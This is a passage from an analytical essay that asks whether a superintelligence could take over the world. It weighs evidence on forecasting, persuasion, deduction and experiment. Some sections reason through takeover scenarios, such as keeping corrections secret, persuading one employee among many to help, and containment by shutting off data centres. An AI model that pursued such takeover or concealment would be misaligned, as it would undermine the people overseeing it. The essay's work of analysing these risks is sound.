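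People use the same method on a larger scale. A town wall stops raiders from any direction, and a vaccination campaign can protect people without anyone knowing who would have caught the disease. An agent with enough resources for such measures needs less information, though the measures use up some of those resources.

An agent can remove all uncertainty about an outcome and still miss its goal, as when a marble always lands in cup 8 but the agent wants it in cup 1. The theorem also doesn't measure how useful an observation is. The discussion of *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?*, a question posed by the AI researcher John Wentworth, includes a counterexample in which a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. Someone who knows the password can send all million bits, while someone who has to guess it will send about a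 billionth of a bit on average. Fifty bits of the right information can therefore give an agent enormous influence, so counting the bits available to an AI system is a poor way to judge whether it is safe.

### Designs that work whatever the unknowns are

In reply to Lee, Bostrom says that a smarter designer could look for a molecular structure that doesn't depend on unmeasured quantities. In the interview, which Lee quotes in Understanding AI, Bostrom compares such a structure to Lego, whose parts click into place without any measuring. This applies the idea of the bowl to invention, because the design works for many possible values of the unknown quantities.

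Investors and generals have two other ways of coping with unknowns. They can hedge, by dividing their resources between plans that succeed in different circumstances, or keep their options open until they know more. Suppose an unknown quantity is either low or high, and the payoffs are these invented figures:

| Plan | Payoff if low | Payoff if high |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 100 | 0 |
| Design B | 0 | 100 |
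| Hedge: half the money on each | 50 | 50 |
| Robust design | 70 | 70 |
| Wait, measure, then choose A or B | 90 | 90 |

Waiting gives the best result here, but only if somebody can measure the quantity and no rival acts first. Hedging doesn't depend on either condition, but it always spends some money on the wrong design, and some plans, such as a surprise attack, can't be divided. A robust design avoids both problems with hedging, if one exists. Intelligence should help most with this option, because finding the design mainly takes search and calculation.

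Lee replies that ideas are a small part of the work. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament. Lee expects nanotechnology to need years of physical testing and machines as complex as those that make the most advanced computer chips. It would also need a lot of human help, and he thinks people won't help without understanding what they are being asked to do and why.

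Edison's search doesn't show how many materials a better-informed inventor would have had to try, but the Lego comparison has a weakness too. A person building a Lego model can skip measuring the bricks only because the factory has already done it, moulding them all to almost exactly the same size. A molecular designer would similarly need parts whose behaviour was well understood, and would need to know how widely the unknown quantities could vary, since a design that works across the expected range may fail just outside it. Bostrom is probably right that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than people do, but whether it could make a new technology work at the first attempt would depend on how much scientists already knew about the parts.

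### Pendulums, wars and markets

Steering a system takes sensors, actuators (the motors, valves or people that carry out a decision), energy and time. Whichever is less accurate, the sensors or the actuators, limits the result. One reader gave the example of a robot playing pool, which can place a ball no more accurately than its camera can see or its arm can move.

Some valuable goals meet these requirements well. Cooling a data centre, flying a drone and running a chemical plant are like balancing a rod because instruments show errors quickly, engineers know what each correction will do, and no opponent is working against them. An AI system with good equipment could be far better than people at such tasks even if it could not predict anything a year ahead.

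Unlike a pendulum, an enemy in a war can strike when the controller is weakest and use decoys to feed it false information. Each surprise adds uncertainty that the controller has to remove before it can make progress. Orders that take a second to write may also take a week to carry out. Control is still possible against opponents, since the Generals.io agent controlled its games well enough to beat the best human players. But that agent had practised against copies of itself in a perfect simulator, and its orders took effect at once.

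Markets also adapt. If a trader finds that a share always rises on Fridays and buys it on Thursdays, the purchases will push up Thursday's price and shrink the Friday rise. Other traders who notice the pattern will remove the rest of it. Large resources don't guarantee control either. In 1992 the British government spent billions of pounds defending the pound's exchange rate, but traders kept selling, and in September it gave up.

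An attempt to take over the world would include some tasks that are easy to control and some that are hard. Keeping its own computers running would be fairly easy for a superintelligence that already controlled the buildings and the power supply. Dealing with governments would be harder to control, as a war is. The superintelligence might avoid the least controllable parts, as a pinball player avoids the bumpers, but only if it could reach its goal without depending on how people reacted. Frequent corrections would also be harder to keep secret than a single action, because each correction would give people another chance to notice.

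The same arithmetic would apply to people trying to contain an AI system. If the number of computers it was running on doubled every day and officials met once a week, it would be running on 128 times as many computers at each meeting as at the one before. Officials could make up for slow reactions with a strong intervention, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but that would work only if they knew which data centres the system was using.

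## Do AI systems beat experts at forecasting and persuasion?

To steer governments or companies, an AI system would have to predict what people will do and persuade some of them to help. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claimed that trained people are already about as good at prediction and persuasion as any machine is likely to become.

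Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to resemble chess, in which machines far surpass people. They offer two concrete tests, predicting that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They expect this to hold "particularly" for teams of people, and "especially" if those teams use "simple automated tools".

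These conditions matter. A machine that beats untrained people, wins by a hair or talks somebody into something harmless hasn't refuted the prediction.

### Why people might be near the ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting needs much less calculation than chess, where a program gains from calculating millions of positions. Once a trained team has used a simple program to combine the polls with the record of similar elections, it has extracted nearly all the useful information in the data. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is close to aleatoric uncertainty, but they think better polling would reduce it for people and machines alike.

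Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think human brains have reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim was never about unaided brains. They argue that people today can forecast an election, unlike a time traveller from the prehistoric savannah, because they have training and tools, and that AI will give them better ones.

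That is a fair reply, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may consult the best AI forecaster, it can copy its answers and never do worse. The prediction can fail only if "simple" tools exclude such a system. Human and AI forecasting are already hard to separate, because many professional forecasters now use AI for their research.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a government will call an election before June. Her Brier score is the square of the difference between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the government calls the election by then and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

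Now let *q* be the chance of an election given everything that anyone could find out beforehand. A forecaster who answers *p* will score, on average,

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

If *q* is 0.7, the first part is 0.21, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second part, the forecaster's own error, is 0.01 for someone who says 80%. In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the second part is already small for trained teams. Nobody can check this directly, because we can observe whether the election happened but not *q*.

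Luck also hides differences between forecasters, as it does in poker. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% will still outscore one who says 70% whenever it happens, which is seven times in ten on average. The better forecaster would need about 230 such questions for a 95% chance of a better total score.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

The usual human standard for forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran large forecasting tournaments and called the most accurate participants superforecasters. In 2015 Mellers and colleagues reported that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In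 the tournaments, teams also did better than individuals.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that the test's questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still led by a modest margin in October 2025.

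By July 2026 that lead had gone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs (p = 0.41), meaning that equally good forecasters could easily differ by as much through chance. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also came close enough to count as level with the superforecasters.

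Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them mostly alone and hardly updated them. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its statistical method for comparing them with newer AI forecasts grows less reliable over time. The questions are also not all geopolitical, since one was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

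Good Judgment also asked whether AI systems were just copying the market. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had matched those prices almost perfectly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this using the benchmark's published data. The scores below use ForecastBench's 0–100 scale, a conversion of the Brier score. On this scale, 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect foresight, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

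| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models did little better than guessing without the market price, and when given the price, they did worse than if they had copied it. These models lack the search tools that Cassi's system uses, so their results don't show how well Cassi would do without a price. But the superforecasters saw the price too, and their score rests on only 57 market questions that have resolved so far. Dominus found that none of the 527 entries demonstrably beat the market after allowing for the number of comparisons, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

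### The Metaculus Cup and the professional team

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The contest, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Entrants had to predict, among other things, the price of Brent crude oil, whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. AI systems came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times, which doesn't give the margins. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system alone and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

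Hundreds of people entered, but few competed seriously. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that only 54 of the 1,130 entrants in the previous Cup answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The best forecasters may not take part, and with only fifty questions, luck affects the results a lot.

Metaculus also runs a series that fits Narayanan and Kapoor's wording better, because it pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus reports that the spring 2026 round included 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The scores below are averages per question. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

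| Season | Bot team's score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), which also reports that four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. For the spring season, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team might really have been slightly better.

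As worded, the forecasting prediction held through the summer of 2026, when AI systems had matched trained teams but hadn't meaningfully outperformed them. This only weakly supports a nearby ceiling, because a system that will eventually far outperform people must also match them at some point. If the bots are still tied with the teams after several more seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will look much more plausible. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is far too small to show whether progress has stopped.

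### Judgement, speed or coverage?

The two contests reward different skills. On ForecastBench, each entrant makes one forecast per market question, so faster updating can't explain why AI systems drew level there. The Metaculus Cup gives the most points to forecasters who stay closest to the right answer for longest, so a bot can gain an advantage by responding to news sooner than a person, even if it understands the news no better.

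Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, thinks speed and coverage explain most of AI systems' success at forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), he writes that AI systems generally have worse judgement than people but need it less. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

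On this account, AI systems are reducing epistemic uncertainty by collecting facts that people could have found but didn't have time to look for. That doesn't mean they can see patterns in those facts that experts would miss. In one comparison of judgement, an AI system did worse than superforecasters. Good Judgment, describing a test by the Financial Times, says the superforecasters were certain before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting that it would cut interest rates, while the AI system at first put the chance below 90% and later came to agree. The Fed did cut rates, but this is a single case that Good Judgment chose.

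Even if AI forecasts are no more accurate than human ones, an agent can use them for more decisions because they are faster and less expensive. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For $10,000, an organisation could buy 2,000 AI forecasts at $5 each. It could then forecast the result of every small decision it made, and slight improvements in those decisions would add up, as they do for the gambler with the biased coin.

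AI developers can also use past events to improve a model's forecasts. They give the model information only up to a certain date, ask it what happened next, change its instructions and try again. People can't forget what happened and try again in the same way. Testing models on past events partly makes up for the lack of a perfect simulator, but there is only one outcome for each question and no record of what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

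A planner most needs to answer conditional questions about its own actions, such as "Would the government fall if we published this document?", rather than ordinary forecasting questions, such as "Will the government fall?" According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. An AI system could therefore match people at ordinary forecasting and still be worse at choosing what to do.

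### How much room is left above the best forecasters?

Daniel Reeves, who studies prediction, suspects that there isn't much room to improve on simple forecasts. In 2010 he and his co-authors compared prediction markets with simple statistical models and found that the markets' errors were only about 3% smaller for sports results and 6% smaller for cinema takings. The simple models may already have captured most of what anyone could predict.

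Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, answers that sport is a misleading example. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch if the results were obvious. Markets beat a constant guess of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points on sports questions, while Metaculus professionals, answering mostly geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13. World events therefore have more predictable structure than sport, and people have already found some of it.

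Alexander makes rough guesses about how much room for improvement remains. On a scale where GPT-4 scores 0 and perfect foresight would score 100, he puts professional superforecasters at about 35 and the best human team at 40 to 50. He calculates that AI systems would level off at 56 if they improve on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, and at 65 if they improve by as much as Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, claims to beat ordinary superforecasters. He gives about a 70% chance that AI systems will go far beyond top humans.

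These figures are analogies and don't measure an actual limit. A score of 100 is impossible because it would require eliminating aleatoric uncertainty. But the figures show why parity with experts can't settle the argument, since all AI forecasting results through the end of summer 2026 are consistent with a ceiling of either 40 or 65.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

AI systems are clearly better than experts at persuasion, at least in typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person.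 A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best in each expert group could win £1,000. The debaters chose the ten proposals and spent about eight hours of paid time researching them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points above control) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
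| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI systems changed agreement by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. No individual persuader was demonstrably better than the AI average.

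The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

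These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies a second time, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI system nor the canvassers detectably changed how much they gave.

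### Why the AI systems won

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some AI systems write at human length and speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

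Coaching made no statistically significant difference to the debaters, who remained 4.1 points behind the unrestricted AI but tied with the slowed-down AI. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in an average AI conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

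So the AI systems' lead over the best debaters seems to come from saying more, much as the forecasting bots' success comes largely from covering more questions. A slowed-down AI still equalled world-class debaters, which is impressive, but it showed no deeper understanding of how to change someone's mind.

Adding claims also seems to bring diminishing returns. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the claims from 12 to 37 added about four points. If that pattern continued, another four points would take about 114 claims. At the AI systems' usual wordiness, that is around 5,900 words, or about 25 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute, but the conversations lasted only 14 minutes. A more intelligent persuader would therefore soon have to choose better claims instead of adding more, and we can't tell from the experiments how much that would help.

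### Did anyone act against their own interest?

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which none of these experiments tested. Changing your mind about a policy isn't an action, and although giving 21 pence to a children's charity costs money, many people who do it are glad they did. A closer test would pay participants for choosing well and reward the persuader for talking them into choosing badly.

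The human debaters also lacked tools that the prediction allows. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so debaters couldn't paste in facts from a prepared file. If the volume of facts is what persuades people, such a file might have narrowed the gap. The participants had also signed up for paid conversations with strangers, whereas someone with something to lose can end the conversation or ask a friend for advice.

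The results do count against one of the reasons for the prediction. The chatbot's persuasive effect was more than 1.5 times that of champion debaters, which shouldn't have happened if trained people were close to the ceiling in persuasion, as Narayanan and Kapoor supposed. The ceiling for typed conversation is at least somewhat higher than the best people reach unaided. We don't know how much higher, and the ceiling may be much lower for persuading somebody to do something harmful.

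### Does chaos in the brain protect people?

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives a reason to expect a low limit on how well a superintelligence could manipulate people. Where neurons behave chaotically, errors typically multiply in less than a second, so even the best physically possible computer copy of a person's brain would soon stop matching the original. Some people imagine that a superintelligence could try thousands of messages on such a copy and send the one that worked, but the copy's reaction would be a poor guide to what the person would do.

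AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument has limits, because some of what brains do isn't chaotic and some chaotic behaviour has predictable averages. People already predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other's place. AI Impacts proposes comparing its argument with the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but hadn't done so at the time of writing.

The argument from chaos seems sound as an objection to brain copying, but Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems persuaded people without simulating anyone. The systems gave people many facts and shifted their average opinion. Chaos may partly explain why a particular person does or doesn't respond, but it offers little protection against a method that works on enough people.

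Whether predicting average behavior is enough depends on the plan. An AI system that needs one particular official to open a door has to predict what that person will do, which chaos may prevent. Its chances are better if any employee of a large company could help. If a message had a 5% chance of persuading each employee, and they decided independently, it would have a 92% chance of persuading at least one of fifty. But most of the fifty would refuse, and any of them could report the message.

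## How much can be worked out from existing information, and how much needs experiment?

AI forecasters caught up with human forecasters largely by reading more of what people had already written. A superintelligence trying to invent a drug or a weapon might also need facts that nobody has recorded. It could try to deduce them from what people already know, or run experiments, which take time, equipment and usually human help.

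### Physics from a falling apple

The boldest claim about deduction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world like ours, except that the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star every second, in what looks like a code. The signal stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid. After years of study, their two main theories are that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to fixed rules.

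Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. A third grid shows how the objects accelerate, which forces the physicists to revise their equations. By the fifth, the grids look almost exactly as expected.

The senders are rather dim aliens who are running humanity's universe on a computer. People live through half a billion years in three of the aliens' days, so they think roughly 60 billion times faster than the aliens. In that time they learn the aliens' psychology, get onto their internet and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines.

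Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence his senses gave him. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, although it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who also played Stockfish at odds, published a detailed reply in April 2023. titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further than points near its edge, and some patches vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. These changes are enough to suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. But once 20 frames have established a steady acceleration, the twenty-first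 adds very little.

A theory of gravity is much harder to get from the video. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together, which seems to count against it. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is under three trillionths of a newton. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, roughly seven billion times as much. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

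General relativity is even harder to work out, because its predictions are so close to Newton's. One of the main clues was that Mercury's orbit drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory implies. Astronomers found this with telescopes and long records, and a webcam pointed at an apple would not detect it.

At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and a field of grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity. A superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

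### When more data doesn't help

The two writers agree on the underlying rule. Suppose A and B are rival hypotheses. Then

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × P(data if A) / P(data if B).

Data that are twice as probable under A as under B supply one bit of evidence for A, and data that are four times as probable supply two bits. In the story, 128 bits of the second grid are enough to choose between the theories. That is realistic if, for example, the five-dimensional theory correctly predicts nine bits in ten and its rival does no better than chance. Each new bit then supplies about 0.53 bits of evidence on average, so 128 of them supply about 68, which multiplies the odds in favor of the five-dimensional theory by 2⁶⁸, or about 300 billion billion.

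If A and B make the data equally probable, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. This is the difficulty with the apple, for which titotal suggests several explanations that a webcam can't tell apart:

| Why the apple falls | What the webcam should record | What could test this |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's mass attracts it | Steady acceleration | Comparing gravity at sea level and on a mountain |
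| The camera is in a spaceship that is speeding up | Steady acceleration | Looking out of the window |
| Objects near the ground accelerate downwards at a fixed rate | Steady acceleration | Comparing gravity at sea level and on a mountain |

If each frame supplies no evidence, a million frames supply none either. The predictions do differ very slightly, however. In Newton's theory, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth, so in falling one metre it would travel about 50 billionths of a metre further than at a fixed acceleration. But a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre, 20,000 times that distance. Averaging over a huge number of falls could in principle reveal the difference, unless something else, such as a faint draught, always pushed the apple by a similar amount in the same direction.

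Yudkowsky states the same limits. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and it provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He thinks people wrongly assume that a limit must be low because it exists. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that needs infinite computing power. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in its program.

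By that standard, general relativity starts with a reasonable chance, because its equations are short. Some readers defended the story by arguing that a program for them would take less than a kilobyte, while a few pictures contain megabytes. But if general relativity takes 1,000 bits more to write down than a fixed acceleration does, the video has to supply 1,000 bits of evidence in its favour just to make the two equally likely, and pixels that both hypotheses predict equally well supply none, however many megabytes they fill. The program must also specify the camera's position and an unseen planet about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view.

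So titotal seems right that the video could not give a superintelligence good reason to believe general relativity. But Yudkowsky claimed only that it would have thought of the theory, and thinking of it could be valuable even without evidence. Someone whose list of hypotheses already includes the right one knows which observation to make next, and may need one well-chosen experiment where others would need dozens.

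*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses Einstein's discovery of general relativity from scarce data as a case study. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that current AI systems are good at finding patterns and are quickly mastering formal proof, but have no mechanism for inventing new explanations. If so, they lack the ability that Yudkowsky imagined, though a superintelligence as defined here would have it.

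A real AI system would start from centuries of scientific papers, as titotal accepts, rather than from an apple. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story read the aliens' physics papers, and they learn more from the experiments than the aliens did. The practical question is how much of what an agent needs is already recorded somewhere.

### Can a simulator replace experience?

A machine that lacks data could try to generate its own. Isaac King, a reader of Timothy B. Lee's first essay, objected that the laws of physics are simple and fixed, like the rules of chess. He argued that an AI system could therefore simulate the world and practise in the simulation, as AlphaZero practised chess.

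In reply, Lee's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, agrees that simulation works for simple mechanical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation, and the skill carried over to a real hand, with some caveats. The simulator didn't have to be perfect, partly because OpenAI varied details such as friction and the size of the cube, so the software learned to cope with a range of conditions that included something close to the real ones. Bostrom's robust designs rely on the same idea.

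Lee says that for harder tasks, people have to measure the world before they can simulate it. His main example is the robotaxi company Waymo, which said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The real miles made the simulated ones useful because engineers could compare the simulator with what had happened on the road.

When Lee wrote, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver. But they handled unusual traffic poorly, had trouble following directions from police officers, and did not carry passengers on freeways. Lee's explanation is that accurately simulating an officer directing traffic would require simulating the officer's brain. He concludes that thousands of lifetimes of practice had not made the software superhuman, though it was already better than most people at avoiding crashes. Waymo began offering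 freeway rides to the public in November 2025, but it is unclear whether better simulation or more real driving made the difference, since the company kept doing both.

A single mistake among thousands of steps can destroy a rocket. Somebody may order a part that can't stand the temperature, forget a line in the pre-launch checklist, or fail to allow for fuel sloshing in a tank. Lee argues that engineers who knew enough to simulate these failures would usually know enough to avoid them anyway, and that a simulator will leave out the failures they don't know about.

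This seems too pessimistic about sloshing. It follows from known laws of fluid motion, so a sufficiently detailed simulation might reveal it to engineers who had never thought of it, though it wouldn't reveal a forgotten line in a checklist, which doesn't follow from any law. More intelligence would probably reduce both kinds of mistake, and even small reductions matter in a long project. If each of 5,000 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hiding a fatal error, the rocket has about a 61% chance of working first time. If the chance of an error per step falls to 1 in 100,000, that rises to 95%.

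Lee's hardest case is an AI system planning a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, what secret weapons Taiwan's allies have, how good morale is on both sides and whether the American public would support intervention. None of this follows from first principles, and China can't hold practice invasions to check the AI's simulator. A reader commented that destruction is easier than creation, and that disabling a car is easier than driving one through traffic. An AI that only had to cause damage could therefore succeed with a cruder simulator, but it would still need to know where its targets were.

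### Why Edison needed so many trials

Lee takes Thomas Edison's 1,600 trials of filament materials as evidence that inventors learn mostly from the world. But the number of trials an invention takes depends on what the inventor already knows. Suppose exactly one of the 1,600 materials works. Identifying it takes only 10.6 bits of information, but testing one material at a time takes about 800 trials on average. If tables of known properties let the inventor rule out 99% of the materials, only 16 remain, and the average drops to eight or nine trials.

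The tables let an inventor reuse experiments that other people ran for other purposes, but somebody still had to run those experiments to measure the properties. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another reply to Yudkowsky's apple claim, similarly argues that a system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge that came from somewhere else. A superintelligence could reuse far more of this knowledge than any person, but it would save the fewest trials in subjects where nobody has measured much yet.

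An inventor with enough equipment can also run trials at the same time. If each filament takes a day to test, testing 800 takes over two years with one lamp but only a day with 800 lamps. Running trials at the same time doesn't help when the result of one determines what to try next.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics needs the fewest new facts from the world, and AI systems have advanced very quickly in it. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. The best AI system solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

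These problems have known answers, and another recent success also involved a known result. Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its Claude model wrote largely on its own in 11 days. Mathematicians had accepted a proof since the 1990s, but nobody had fully translated it into a language in which a program can verify every step. With such a program, an AI system can immediately check whether a step is valid, as it can check a chess move against the rules, and it needs no equipment except a computer.

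The evidence from laboratory work is more mixed. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) notes that most AI discoveries have come in fields where people can verify a result quickly, and describes two tests in fields where verification takes longer.

In the simpler test, Claude Opus 5 analysed raw measurements that a contract laboratory had already made of one chemical sample, using two kinds of instrument. It took 23 minutes for one file and 19 for the other, and found a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. Four peaks in the data were ambiguous. Claude suggested that they came from hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed adding heavy water, which would make such peaks shrink or vanish. This could test Claude's explanation because rival explanations predicted a different result. The laboratory had independently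 run the same check three days after its first measurement. When Claude received the results, it first reported that all four peaks had vanished, then checked its work and found that only two had.

In the other, much larger test, Anthropic asked two Claude models to design small proteins that would bind to particular target proteins, as many medicines do. The models had 24 or 48 hours for each session and used existing specialist software to design the proteins and predict their shapes. People wrote detailed instructions, approved requests such as network access, fixed technical faults and ordered the finished designs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 of the designs, and 354 worked. Fourteen of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked.

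The last column below shows how many designs you would have to test for a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, if every design had the same independent chance of success.

| Designer | Designs that worked | Designs to test |
|---|---|---|
| Typical projects, by Anthropic's estimate | 10–15% | 19–29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets at once | 22.6% | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets at once | 26.7% | 10 |
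| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% | 7 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that these results come from the company that sells Claude and have not had outside peer review. The two companies that tested the proteins are independent, however. Success rates ranged from 0% to 90% across targets. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein with a smooth, flexible surface was shown to work.

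On average, the models needed perhaps a third to a half as many trials as usual, but that still leaves a good deal of testing. They also relied on many earlier experiments. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* notes that AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning program that predicts protein shapes, owes its strength to specialised data that scientists collected over decades. Few fields have comparable data.

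Faster design also doesn't speed up the tests, which take weeks. If a specialist needs four weeks to design a protein and a laboratory needs three to test it, even instant design only shortens the job from seven weeks to three.

### Could nanotechnology work first time?

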